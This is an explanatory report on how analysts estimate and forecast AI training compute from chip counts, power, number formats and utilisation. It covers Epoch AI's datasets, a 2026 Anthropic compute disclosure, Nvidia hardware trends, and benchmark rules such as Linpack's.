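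An analyst can estimate a company's chip count from its reported electric power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains how to do this for OpenAI, which mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI adds each year have the same mix as Nvidia's sales that year, allowing for some delay, and divides the added power by the power per chip. The power per chip has to include a share of the rest of the server. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, so 32 megawatts of computing equipment corresponds to about 25,000 H100s. Counting only the chip's own 700 watts would give almost 46,000. The result covers the company's whole fleet, which also serves customers and runs experiments, so the analyst still has to guess how much of it a single training run used.

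A training run's compute can also be estimated from its cost. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $40 million at $4 per H100-hour, with 30% utilisation in BF16, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If it means $80 million at $2 per H100-hour, with 50% utilisation in FP8, the total is 1.4 × 10²⁶, or 13 times as many. Chip-hours account for a factor of four, the format for a factor of two and utilisation for a factor of 1.7.

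When even this kind of information is missing, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It uses models with known training compute to fit a curve relating compute to score on each benchmark, then finds the compute that would produce the scores of the model in question. For leading models from 2024, it fitted the curves only to models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. The method overestimates compute if the developer has better training techniques than those used for the comparison models, because better techniques raise scores without adding operations.

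Epoch AI labels its estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative". The 90% confidence interval extends by a factor of 3 in either direction for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. An estimate that involves guessing only the utilisation is still "confident". Not knowing the number format can make it "likely" instead, as with MedBERT, a medical language model. Its developers reported a week of training on one V100 but not the precision or whether they used tensor cores, which Epoch AI says could change the estimate by a factor of four. The GPT-4 estimate is "speculative" because the model's training time and hardware come from second-hand reports. A "speculative" estimate of 10²⁶ operations would have a 90% confidence interval from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷.

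### One run, three totals

Suppose a reliable leak reveals only that a developer used 25,000 H100s for 90 days. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so the run used 1.94 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. If the analyst assumes 40% utilisation, the compute estimate still depends on which peak specification they choose.

| Peak used | Trillion operations per second per chip | Estimated total at 40% utilisation |
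|---|---|---|
| Dense BF16 | 989 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Dense FP8 | 1,979 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Sparse FP8, used by mistake | 3,958 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

The first two totals describe different runs that would look the same from outside. The third is wrong because it counts operations that the chips skipped.

The 40% utilisation in every row is an assumption. Nvidia reached 40% of the FP8 peak with Llama 3.1 405B on H100s, but in a carefully tuned benchmark. If matrix multiplication takes 70% of the BF16 training time, FP8 utilisation would be 31%, as calculated earlier, and the FP8 total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If it takes only 50% of the time, the total would be 1.0 × 10²⁶. An FP8 run on these chips could therefore have used from 1.3 to 2 times as many operations as a BF16 run.

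The estimate also depends on utilisation and training time. Utilisation of 30% to 50% gives a BF16 total between 5.8 × 10²⁵ and 9.6 × 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues estimate that leading training runs usually last two to four months, which at 40% utilisation would give between 5.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶. If the 90 days are calendar days, the 40% must also account for restarts and other lost time.

These errors multiply, but they can also cancel. If the chip count and the peak could each be off by a factor of two, and the duration and utilisation each by a factor of 1.5, the total could be off by a factor of nine in the worst case. If the errors are independent, a more typical combined error is about a factor of three. But they may not be independent, because an analyst who thinks a developer is highly capable will tend to assume more chips, a faster format and higher utilisation.

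When several processes in different formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak of the shortest format, because they consider an overestimate the safer error for assessing risk. Regulators may prefer the higher total for this reason, but for a forecaster overestimates are no better than underestimates.

### What agreement between the formulas can show

The comparison by Erben and colleagues is the main evidence that the hardware formula works. Across their 23 models, the two sets of estimates differed by 1.4 times on average and had an R² of 0.897. R² measures how much of the variation in one set the other accounts for, and 1 would be a perfect match. Erben and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of two, even though some of the inputs were guesses.

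An R² of 0.897 can still leave large discrepancies in individual estimates, because training totals span many orders of magnitude. If the calculation used logarithms, as is usual for such data, and the totals had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the typical discrepancy would be about a factor of two. That would be precise enough to distinguish a small model from a large one, but not a BF16 run from an FP8 run.

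Some of the agreement may also be circular. Developers often calculate MFU from 6ND, so putting that MFU into the hardware formula gives 6ND again, whether or not 6ND was accurate. The sample does not show how many of the 23 models have this problem.

More importantly, all 23 developers had disclosed the details that both formulas need, so the comparison tests the arithmetic with mostly correct inputs. For a secret run, the analyst has to guess the inputs, and an R² from open models does not measure how good those guesses are. Companies that publish these details may train differently from those that do not. The two formulas can also agree and both be too low, for example if the developer described pretraining but left out a long stage of reinforcement learning.

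### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), providing a rare check on estimates of undisclosed training runs. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan also wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records. He attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress.

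Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, added the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that some models were well below 10²⁶ FLOPs. McCandlish also repeated Anthropic's support for a lower legal threshold and acknowledged that releasing the information had a competitive downside. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than other developers but cannot see their data. If it is right, estimates based on test scores would tend to be too high for Claude in particular.

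The disclosure gives an upper bound for "most" models but no total for any one of them, and it does not establish which number format Anthropic used. Performing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation would take about 32,500 H100s in BF16 or about 16,200 in FP8.

backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic had clarified that the figure includes post-training, including reinforcement learning. Pretraining alone must therefore have used even less compute. backslashN worried that the disclosure was bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since dangerous models might need fewer chips than the agreements' designers had assumed.

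Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of training runs on the forum, replied with a revised guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. The H100 figures are equivalents and do not indicate which chips Anthropic used.

| Assumption | Before the disclosure | After the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining operations | 3 × 10²⁶ | About a quarter as many |
| Number format | FP8 | BF16 |
| Hardware | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |
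| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Utilisation when serving users | 60% to 70% | Perhaps 40% |

Both formulas reproduce these numbers fairly well. With three months of training at 40% utilisation, 50,000 H100s in FP8 perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations and 25,000 in BF16 perform 7.7 × 10²⁵, as in the first row of the worked example above. With 6ND, the old assumptions about parameters and tokens give 3.0 × 10²⁶ and the new ones give 7.3 × 10²⁵. Changing the format and halving the number of chips each lower the estimate by a factor of two.

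Nesov had assumed FP8 because Nvidia's Rubin chip has an unusually large speed advantage in that format, which suggested that Nvidia expected its customers to train in it. The inference was reasonable, but Rubin came out after the Opus 4 models first appeared, and a chip maker's plans are weak evidence about what a particular customer did earlier.

Nesov based the rest of the revision on Anthropic's prices. With 120 tokens per parameter, a quarter of the compute would imply half as many parameters, or about 325 billion. A model that small would be so cheap to run that Anthropic's prices would imply a higher profit margin than Nesov thought plausible, unless the chips serving it ran at only about 30% utilisation. Nesov compromised by assuming fewer tokens per parameter, a somewhat larger model and utilisation of around 40%. Because Nesov could adjust several assumptions, the disclosure did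 not show that Anthropic trained in BF16. Another forecaster could have kept FP8 and reduced the number of chips by more.

The revision also affects estimates for models that the disclosure may not cover. Nesov thinks the larger Mythos and Fable models probably used more than 10²⁶ operations, which is consistent with the disclosure because it says only "most". For an even larger model that Anthropic might start training in January 2027, Nesov now expects 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations in BF16, down from an earlier estimate of 6 × 10²⁷ in FP8.

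Epoch AI does not seem to have published a response. The newest item in its list of publications, *Our latest work*, is from December 3, the day before the disclosure. Ritchie wrote on December 7 that no developer had directly reported the training compute of any of the leading models on Our World in Data's timeline, and called on AI companies to publish a figure for each model.

### Estimating operations from power readings

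Inspectors with access to the hardware would not need to guess utilisation. Two prototypes estimate the number of operations from the hardware's own measurements, without access to the developer's code or data. The earlier one ran on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer, with a median error below 10%. The later one, from 2026, used a server with two V100 GPUs connected by a fast link.

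The method relies on the fact that arithmetic uses energy. In simplified form, the estimate is

operations = (energy used − energy for other work) / energy per operation

The energy used excludes what the chips would have consumed while idle. "Other work" includes reading memory, sending data between the chips and running the rest of the board. The researcher found the energy per operation by running training jobs with known totals, then applied it to other jobs.

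The test jobs were small language models of 88 different shapes, with 3 to 32 layers and widths of 512 to 2,048. They trained on random tokens, and the researcher kept only jobs in which the chips were active at least 80% of the time. Each job ran ten times. The researcher used two thirds of the shapes for calibration and the rest for testing, and repeated this with 200 random splits. Software calculated the correct totals from the sizes of the matrices, so they were nominal operations.

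| Estimator | Median error |
|---|---|
| Power, memory activity and traffic between chips | 15.1% |
| Power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network using all the readings | 10.4% |

Adding memory and traffic readings to the simple three-input estimator made it slightly worse, so ordinary power meters might be enough for a practical system. But although its median error was lower, the three-input estimator was off by more than 20% on many jobs.

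The researcher then tried to fool the estimator, as a developer hiding a large run might. The most effective strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% too low. The same person designed both the estimator and the attacks under time pressure, so a determined developer could probably cause larger errors.

An error of 10%, or even 41%, is small compared with the factor-of-31 uncertainty in a speculative estimate. However, the tests ran on two V100s, which avoid most of the problems of a large training run, such as failed servers and pipeline stages waiting for work. Tests on two chips also cannot show how errors add up across thousands. Every test job used FP16, the shortest floating-point format the V100 supports, so the tests did not cover a change of format.

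Such a change could cause a larger error than any of the attacks. An H100 that draws 700 watts while performing 400 trillion useful BF16 operations per second uses 1.75 joules per trillion operations. It would use about 0.9 joules if it drew the same power while reaching the 784 trillion per second of Nvidia's FP8 benchmark. An estimator calibrated on BF16 would therefore count only about half of the operations in an FP8 run. For 25,000 H100s running for 90 days, its estimate would be roughly 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 1.5 × 10²⁶. Inspectors would need a separate calibration for each format and a way to find out which format the chips were using.

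## How the choice of format and peak changes hardware trends and forecasts

Using the wrong format can make an estimate for one training run wrong by a factor of two or four. The same error does little harm to a trend if it affects every point equally, but it changes the slope if it affects only the newest points. Nvidia's specifications make it easy to inflate only the newest points by accident, because analysts usually cite the A100's dense 16-bit peak, while the first figure Nvidia lists for Rubin is a sparse 4-bit peak.

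### One chip series measured four ways

The table below lists peak rates for Nvidia's main AI chip from 2020 to 2026, in trillions of operations per second. Figures not in earlier tables come from Nvidia's A100 datasheet and its pages for the GB200, GB300 and Rubin. Where Nvidia gives only a sparse BF16 peak, the table shows half that figure. The last column multiplies each chip's dense rate in each format by the number of bits in that format and shows the highest result.

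| Chip | Dense BF16 | Best dense format | Best format with sparsity | Bit-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 1,248 (INT4) | 2,496 | 4,992 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 1,979 (FP8) | 3,958 | 15,832 |
| GB200 (2024) | 2,500 | 10,000 (FP4) | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| GB300 (2025) | 2,500 | 15,000 (FP4) | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | 35,000 (FP4) | 50,000 | 140,000 |
| Total growth | 12.8 times | 28 times | 20 times | 28 times |
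| Growth per year | 1.53 times | 1.74 times | 1.65 times | 1.74 times |

Including sparsity lowers the growth rate because it doubles the A100's peak but raises Rubin's by only 43%. Bit-weighted performance grew as fast as peak performance in the best dense format because that format has four bits at both ends of the series. The A100's bit-weighted performance is 4,992 whether measured in BF16, INT8 or INT4.

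Dividing Rubin's peak of 50,000 trillion operations per second in sparse FP4 by the A100's 312 trillion in dense BF16 gives 160, or growth of 2.3 times a year. None of the four measures grew at that rate. It appears only in this mixed comparison, where the newer chip is faster, uses a shorter format and has a peak that counts operations on skipped zeros. Dividing Rubin's dense FP4 peak by the same 312 trillion gives 112, or 2.2 times a year. This is easier to defend, since 312 trillion is the A100's BF16 training peak and Nvidia presents dense FP4 as Rubin's training rate. However, it applies only to developers who switch to FP4.

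Over four more years, performance would grow 5.5-fold at 1.53 times a year and 30-fold at 2.33 times a year.

Even for an old chip like the A100, the best listed format depends on the document, because another Nvidia datasheet has no INT4 row. With INT8 as the starting point, peak throughput in the best dense format grew 56-fold from the A100 to Rubin, or 1.96 times a year. A trend that uses INT8 throughout would fall, because Rubin's INT8 peak is 60% below the A100's.

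Mixing dense and sparse peaks can also create apparent growth between neighbouring generations. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists 2.25 quadrillion BF16 operations per second for the B200 and 5 quadrillion for the B300, but the first figure is dense and the second is sparse. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, BF16 and FP8 rates did not change between the GB200 and the GB300, and only FP4 and memory improved.

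Memory bandwidth is a useful check because it does not depend on a number format. It rose from 2.04 terabytes per second on the larger A100 to 19.2 on Rubin, a factor of 1.45 a year, which is slightly slower than dense BF16 throughput. Bandwidth specifications can change too: Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported 22 terabytes per second for Rubin in January 2026, which would have made the growth a factor of 1.49 a year.

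### How much of the growth came from formats

Epoch AI avoids mixing formats by fitting a separate trend to each one. The distances between these trends are the average speedups over ordinary FP32 given earlier, such as 13 times for INT8. According to Epoch AI, the new formats account for about half of the overall improvement since they appeared.

"Half" makes sense on a logarithmic scale, because the gains multiply. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites performance per chip growing 1.28 times a year in FP32 and 1.38 times in FP16. Nine years at 1.28 multiplies performance by 9, and moving to INT8 multiplies it by a further 13, so the format change accounts for slightly more than half of the total gain on that scale. The share is similar from the A100 to Rubin. The gain from BF16 to dense FP4 is 112-fold, with a factor of 12.8 from the faster chip and 8.75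 from the format, so the format accounts for 46% on a logarithmic scale.

Nvidia's own accounting gives a comparable result. *Hardware for Deep Learning*, by its chief scientist (Dally, 2023), divides a thousandfold gain over ten years into four factors. A later version of the slide, on the US National Academies website, extends the series to the B200 and shows a 5,000-fold gain over twelve years.

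| Source of the gain | Up to the H100 | Up to the B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 times | 32 times |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 times | 12.5 times |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 times | 3 times |
| Sparsity | 2 times | 2 times |
| Chip area | – | 2 times |
| Product | 1,000 times | 4,800 times |

A matrix instruction multiplies whole blocks of numbers at once. Fetching and decoding an instruction takes about 20 times as much energy as a single 16-bit multiply-add, but only about a fifth as much as the arithmetic in a matrix instruction.

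On a logarithmic scale, changes in number format account for 40% of the thousandfold gain and sparsity for another 10%. The chart's axis is labelled INT8, but the series begins with 3.94 trillion FP32 operations per second on the 2012 K20X and ends with 4,000 trillion sparse FP8 operations per second on the H100. According to Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, IEEE Spectrum was the first to call this growth "Huang's Law", after Nvidia's chief executive.

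Dally's factor of 16 for formats is open to question. FP32 has four times as many bits as FP8, so if each halving of the bits doubled the rate, the gain would be only 4. The area of the multipliers would suggest a factor of 16. Dividing the credit between formats and instructions is therefore partly a matter of judgement.

Without formats and sparsity, the thousandfold gain shrinks to 31 times, or about 1.4 times a year, almost the same as the FP16 trend that Pilz and colleagues cite. For the B200, doubling the chip area and raising the gain from process improvements from 2.5 to 3 times should make the chip 2.4 times as fast in any given format. This is close to the 2.5-fold increase in dense BF16 peak from the H100 to the GB200.

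### Why format gains are steps with a floor

Moving to a shorter number format, such as from BF16 to FP8, raises the operation rate once. If the trends for different formats are parallel, the operation rate then grows as fast as it did before the move. A trend line fitted to points from both before and after the move therefore overstates the growth within each format.

If chips again become 12.8 times as fast in a fixed format over the next six years, repeating the 112-fold gain from BF16 on the A100 to dense FP4 on Rubin would require shorter formats to supply another factor of 8.75. If each halving of the bits doubles the speed, this takes slightly more than three halvings, which would reduce each number from 4 bits to less than half a bit.

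Formats cannot go below one bit per number, and the practical limit is probably higher. Block scales take the same space even when the numbers get shorter. NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per number including its scales, so a 2-bit format with the same scales would take 2.5 bits and reduce memory traffic by a factor of 1.8 relative to NVFP4, instead of 2. Training already loses some quality at 4 bits and needs longer formats for some layers.

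Nvidia has partly avoided this limit by improving short formats far more than BF16, so Rubin's FP4 peak is 8.75 times its BF16 peak instead of 4 times. Chip makers can continue to favour short formats, but a chip has a fixed area and power budget, so this gain is also limited.

### The units that datasets use

Epoch AI and its co-authors use a different unit in each of three leading datasets. Pilz and colleagues measure about 500 AI supercomputers by their dense 16-bit peak, because 92% of the systems in their analysis support 16-bit formats. They also considered using each system's highest rate in any format from 8 to 32 bits. That measure would have made early systems with 8-bit support look more powerful than they were in practice, because few developers trained in 8 bits at the time. Forecasts based on that measure would also imply that the shift to shorter formats will continue, which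 they say they cannot claim. They acknowledge that the 16-bit measure misses what companies gained by switching to shorter formats.

The choice barely affects their main result, but it changes the explanation.

| Growth per year, leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 16-bit | 8-bit (from July 2021) | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total performance | 2.54 times | 2.60 times | 2.55 times |
| Number of chips | 1.60 times | 1.69 times | 1.46 times |
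| Performance per chip | 1.60 times | 1.54 times | 1.77 times |
| Performance per watt | 1.34 times | 1.26 times | 1.51 times |
| Total performance, company-owned systems only | 2.69 times | 3.17 times | 3.00 times |

More chips and better chips contributed equally to growth in 16-bit performance, but better chips contributed more when performance is measured at the highest rate. The choice of measure matters more for company-owned systems, whose performance grew 3.17 times a year at the highest rate and 2.69 times a year in 16-bit terms. Over five years, the faster growth gives 2.3 times as much performance. Part of that gap may come from the shorter 8-bit series.

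Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures sales in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's dense 8-bit peak (FP8 or INT8) by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips sold. Epoch AI chose 8-bit formats because it believes they are now widely used for inference, and for training at major labs. It argues that another format would usually give the same answer, because rates tend to double when the number of bits halves. The next table tests this with dense peaks.

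| H100-equivalents per chip | 16-bit | 8-bit (Epoch AI's unit) | Bit-weighted | Best dense format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v4 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Google TPU7x | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 17.7 |

The argument holds for the TPU7x and, apart from INT4, for the A100. It fails for the TPU v4, which is no faster in 8 bits than in 16, and for Nvidia's newest chips. A million Rubin chips could count as 4, 8.8 or 17.7 million H100s, depending on the number format. Replacing GB300s with the same number of Rubins would multiply computing capacity by 3.5 in H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's unit, but by only 1.6 in BF16. H100-equivalents will therefore tend to grow faster than 16-bit capacity as Rubin's share of sales rises.

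### Growth in capacity and in performance per dollar

The total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, and Nvidia accounts for over 60% of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total above 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter surged in 2023 and has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5 times a year.

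Better chips account for part of the growth in computing power. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% to roughly 800,000 chips, but their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. Most of Epoch AI's sales estimates have a 90% interval that extends by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

Epoch AI measures price trends using bit-weighted performance. By this measure, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was only about 6% a year until mid-2024, when buyers moved to the Blackwell generation. After that, performance per dollar roughly doubled each year.

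Bit-weighting favours the GB300, which is 1.5 times as fast as the GB200 in FP4 but no faster in BF16. In late 2025, the GB300 offered 2.33 times as much bit-weighted performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, and the GB200 offered 1.76 times as much. At its BF16 rate, the GB300's advantage over the H100 falls to about 1.55 times, so it is a worse buy than the GB200 for a developer who trains in BF16.

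The GB300 made up more than half of the tracked spending in that quarter, so the choice of unit affects the whole trend. Fitting the same kind of trend to Epoch AI's quarterly figures, with the GB300 at its BF16 rate, gives growth of about 40% a year instead of 49%.

Prices also distort comparisons between vendors. Epoch AI uses the sale price for Nvidia's chips but roughly the procurement cost for Google's and Amazon's, because those two companies mostly use their own chips or rent them out. This makes Google's and Amazon's chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

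### Equal totals and unequal training ability

Two countries with the same number of H100-equivalents may not be able to train the same models. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each have 2 million H100-equivalents. "Nvidiana" has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest and 600,000 H100s and H800s. "Huaweiopolis" has about 7 million chips, but only 50,000 are among the newest and close to 6.5 million are older or weaker.

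ChinaTalk gives three reasons why Nvidiana would be ahead. First, an 8-bit measure leaves out the FP4 performance of new chips. If the newest chips were all GB300s, counting their FP4 peak would add about 1.5 million H100-equivalents to Nvidiana's total and only 250,000 to Huaweiopolis's. Second, weaker chips often have slower memory. Third, a larger number of chips has to exchange more data over links that are much slower than memory.

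The argument about links is convincing for large training runs. ChinaTalk goes further and says that slow links could stop training from converging. But in standard training the chips wait for one another before each update, so slow links would lengthen the run without changing its result. The precision argument depends on how much training uses FP4, and there is still little evidence about that.

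Measuring weaker chips in H100-equivalents can understate how well they perform inference. Huaweiopolis has many H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Pilz and colleagues note that the H20 has about one-seventh of the H100's computing power but performs comparably in some inference workloads because of its high memory bandwidth. Epoch AI now measures inference separately with an index that also covers memory and communication between chips. By this measure, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

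### What forecasts assume

Pilz and colleagues forecast that the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 will have a peak of 2 × 10²² 16-bit operations per second. They start from xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and a peak of 2 × 10²⁰ in March 2025, and extend the trend of peak performance growing about 2.5 times a year. The forecast does not account for utilisation. It implies about 2 million chips, each with a dense 16-bit peak of 10,000 trillion operations per second. Rubin's peak is 4,000 trillion, so peak performance per chip would need to grow by only about 1.26 times a year from 2026 to reach that level by 2030.

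Calculating this machine's total training compute requires a number format and a utilisation rate. The table assumes a 90-day run at 40% utilisation in BF16. For the other formats, it assumes that only matrix multiplication speeds up, and that it takes 70% of the BF16 training time.

| Format | Peak relative to BF16 | Utilisation | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1 | 40% | 6.2 × 10²⁸ |
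| FP8, with the H100's ratio | 2 | 31% | 9.6 × 10²⁸ |
| FP8, with Rubin's ratio | 4.4 | 20% | 1.4 × 10²⁹ |
| FP4, with Rubin's ratio | 8.75 | 12% | 1.6 × 10²⁹ |

Changing the format raises the total by up to 2.6 times. Keeping utilisation at 40% in FP4 would give 5.4 × 10²⁹, almost nine times the BF16 total. At the trend's 2.5-fold annual growth, that difference equals about two years and four months of growth. Reflection's Beam run achieved only 13% or 14% of its BF16 peak over the whole training period, and applying that utilisation to the forecast would reduce the 2030 BF16 total to about 2 × 10²⁸.

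Announced data centres need the same conversion before they go on such a chart. Nvidia advertises a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips at 2 × 10²¹ operations per second, a sparse FP4 figure that is ten times the dense BF16 peak of Colossus. In dense BF16, the site's peak is 1.6 × 10²⁰, which is 20% lower than that of Colossus, but the site uses only about a third of the power. Ninety such sites would draw the 9 gigawatts that Pilz and colleagues expect the leading system to need in 2030, and would already supply about 70% of the 16-bit performance they forecast for it.

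Nvidia also projects that Rubin can train a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in one month, using a quarter as many chips as the GB200. Nvidia gives neither the format nor the utilisation. Each Rubin chip would have to do the work of four GB200s, and its peak is 3.5 times as high in FP8 and FP4 but only 1.6 times as high in BF16. The projection is therefore plausible for FP8 and FP4 if Rubin's utilisation is slightly higher. In BF16, its utilisation would have to be 2.5 times that of the GB200. At equal utilisation, a developer training in BF16 would need about 63% as many Rubin chips as GB200s, instead of 25%.

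*Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), an engineer's more cautious assessment, estimates that most unmodified workloads will run 1.5 to 2 times as fast on Rubin as on the GB300, depending on whether computation or communication limits them. The author labels this estimate a hypothesis. It fits the specifications well, since Rubin's BF16 peak is 1.6 times the GB300's and its chip-to-chip bandwidth is twice as high.

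Forecasts of individual training runs are just as sensitive to the choice of format. When Nesov switched from FP8 to BF16 in the January 2027 forecast described earlier, the total fell by a factor of four, which is close to the ratio of Rubin's FP8 peak to its BF16 peak.

### Counting the gain from FP8 twice

Many forecasts of AI capabilities use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. Algorithmic efficiency improves when a new method reaches the same capability with fewer operations. The gain from FP8 can be counted as either training compute or algorithmic efficiency, so a forecaster who combines figures from different sources may count it twice.

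Suppose a developer trains a model in BF16 with 10²⁵ operations. A year later, the developer trains a new model in FP8, using the same chips for the same time. The second run performs twice as many operations, with no loss of quality from the lower precision and no other improvement. The new model is as capable as a BF16 model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

1. One analyst knows the format and counts 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The capability matches the compute, so algorithmic efficiency has not changed. Effective compute is 2 × 10²⁵.
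2. Another analyst assumes BF16 and counts 10²⁵ operations. The model is better than this total would suggest, so the analyst infers that algorithms have become twice as efficient. Effective compute is again 2 × 10²⁵.
3. A forecaster takes the operation count from the first analyst and the efficiency gain from the second. Effective compute is now 4 × 10²⁵, twice the correct figure.

The same error can occur if a developer reports efficiency in chip-hours or dollars. Halving the chip-hours needed for a given capability looks like an algorithmic gain, even if the whole reduction comes from faster arithmetic. Multiplying that apparent gain by an FP8 hardware trend counts the faster arithmetic twice.

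The error is smaller in practice than the datasheets suggest, because FP8 has typically made training 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast rather than twice as fast. Spread over five years, a factor of 1.5 adds about 8% to annual growth. Extrapolation is the larger risk, because a forecaster who treats the duplicated step as part of a trend will repeat it in every later period.

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency depend on training compute totals, which for many models are themselves estimates that assume a number format. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. The scale doesn't use compute data, but measuring algorithmic efficiency means comparing capability with training compute. If the totals for recent models assume BF16 when the developers used FP8, the algorithms will look more efficient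 than they are. There seems to be no published estimate of how much of measured algorithmic progress comes from this error.

Whether to count the gain from a lower-precision format as training compute or as algorithmic efficiency is partly a matter of convention. DeepSeek's FP8 training, for example, needed both FP8 circuits and custom software. Under equal counting, the gain fits naturally under training compute, because the chips perform more operations. Any drop in quality then counts as lower algorithmic efficiency. If a 4-bit run needs 1.45 times as many operations as a BF16 run to reach the same loss, efficiency per operation falls by about 31%, even if the developer saves money by switching.

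## What Linpack, SPEC and MLPerf learned about measuring computers

Comparisons that mix number formats are older than AI chips. In 1991 David Bailey, a computer scientist at NASA, published *Twelve Ways to Fool the Masses*, a satirical guide to reporting the performance of parallel computers. Bailey first advises quoting only 32-bit results, because 64-bit arithmetic is slower, and preferably comparing them with other people's 64-bit results. Other items on the list also have counterparts in AI. One is to present the speed of a program's innermost loop as the speed of the whole program, which is like quoting a matrix-multiplication rate as a training rate. Another is to count operations from an inefficient version of the program, so that repeated work raises the score.

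Google's 24-fold comparison of Ironwood with the supercomputer El Capitan, mentioned earlier, is close to Bailey's first item. Google's figure for Ironwood, 42.5 exaflop/s, was the theoretical peak of 9,216 chips, each performing 4,614 trillion FP8 operations per second (one exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ operations per second). Its figure for El Capitan, 1.7 exaflop/s, was a rate the machine had sustained in a test of 64-bit arithmetic. But El Capitan also has 8-bit circuits. Its roughly 45,000 AMD MI300A chips have a dense FP8 peak of about 1,960 trillion operations per second each, or 88 exaflop/s together, which is about twice Ironwood's peak.

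A benchmark is a standard test with rules for running it and reporting the result. Good rules make misleading comparisons harder. Linpack holds the calculation and its arithmetic constant, SPEC a set of programs, and MLPerf Training the quality of the trained model.

### Linpack and the TOP500

Linpack measures how fast a computer solves a system of linear equations, such as 2x + 3y = 8 and x − y = −1, but with millions of unknowns. The TOP500 project has used it since 1993 to rank supercomputers twice a year. The number of operations follows from Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving such systems:

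1. To remove the first unknown from the other n − 1 equations, the computer subtracts a multiple of the first equation from each of them. This changes about (n − 1)² coefficients, at a cost of one multiplication and one subtraction each, or 2(n − 1)² operations.
2. Removing the second unknown takes about 2(n − 2)² operations, the third 2(n − 3)², and so on.
3. For large n, the sum is about 2n³/3. Working backwards to find the value of each unknown adds roughly 2n².

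With 1,000 equations, step 3 gives 667 million operations for the elimination and 2 million for the rest. The score is this formula's result divided by the running time, so nobody has to count the operations the hardware performs. A system of 25 million equations, about the size that the largest machines solve, takes 1.0 × 10²² operations, which would take El Capitan about 96 minutes.

Crediting operations by formula would be easy to exploit if testers could choose any method. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, but more additions. Applied to large blocks of a matrix, his method saves nearly an eighth of the work, and applying it again inside each block saves nearly an eighth of what remains. Three rounds leave about 67% of the operations. A machine that used them throughout would still get credit for all 2n³/3, so its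 score could be up to 1.5 times its true rate and might exceed its theoretical peak. The TOP500's rules therefore exclude Strassen's method and others like it.

The rules also require 64-bit arithmetic. Rounding errors build up during a long elimination, and a shorter format might leave few correct digits in the answer. The tester puts the solution back into the original equations, and any mismatch must be within a small multiple of the 64-bit rounding error. This check takes only about 2n² operations. A program could pass it by calculating in a shorter format and correcting the answer afterwards, but the rules prohibit this because most of the credited operations would not be 64-bit.

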